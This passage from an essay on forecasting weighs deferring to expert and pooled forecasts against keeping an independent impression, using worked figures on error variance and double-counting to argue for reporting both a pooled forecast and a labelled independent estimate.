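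The argument for deferring is that many well-informed people disagree with her, and she has no strong reason to think her view is the right one. Some of them know things about economics or chip manufacturing that she can't judge. Deferring also tends to make individuals more accurate. In the herding example, each of the twenty people halved their error variance by averaging their estimate with the famous forecast. If she gives her own view a quarter of the weight and the pooled forecast the rest, her forecast is 31 per cent.

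The argument for independence is that a group learns less when its members defer. If each person in that example starts with an error variance of 1, the average of their twenty original estimates has a variance of 0.05. After everyone has moved towards the famous forecast, each member is more accurate, but the average of their forecasts has a variance of 0.26, about five times as large as before.

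Someone who only defers to experts may also be unable to say what would change her mind. 80,000 Hours gives some weight to every group of experts but mostly prefers to work from the evidence. A forecaster who does this can respond to a new trial or a failed product launch without waiting for the next survey.

She can avoid many of these problems by keeping two numbers. She can use 31 per cent for her own decisions, such as whether to start a five-year degree, and give other forecasters the 45 per cent, labelled as her independent impression. Some forecasters already publish figures close to their own impressions for this reason. The two numbers are never fully separate, because her impression came partly from conversations with the people she would be deferring to. The label can also get lost. A minister who hears "45 per cent" will probably assume it is her best estimate, so she should give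 him the 31 per cent figure instead.

Her own impression is more useful to other forecasters than her pooled forecast. Suppose a colleague has already pooled the same survey, superforecasters and insiders, and gives her a quarter of the weight. If she tells him her own impression, 45 per cent, his forecast rises from 27 to 31. If she tells him her pooled forecast, 31, his rises only to 28, because he counts the three groups twice.
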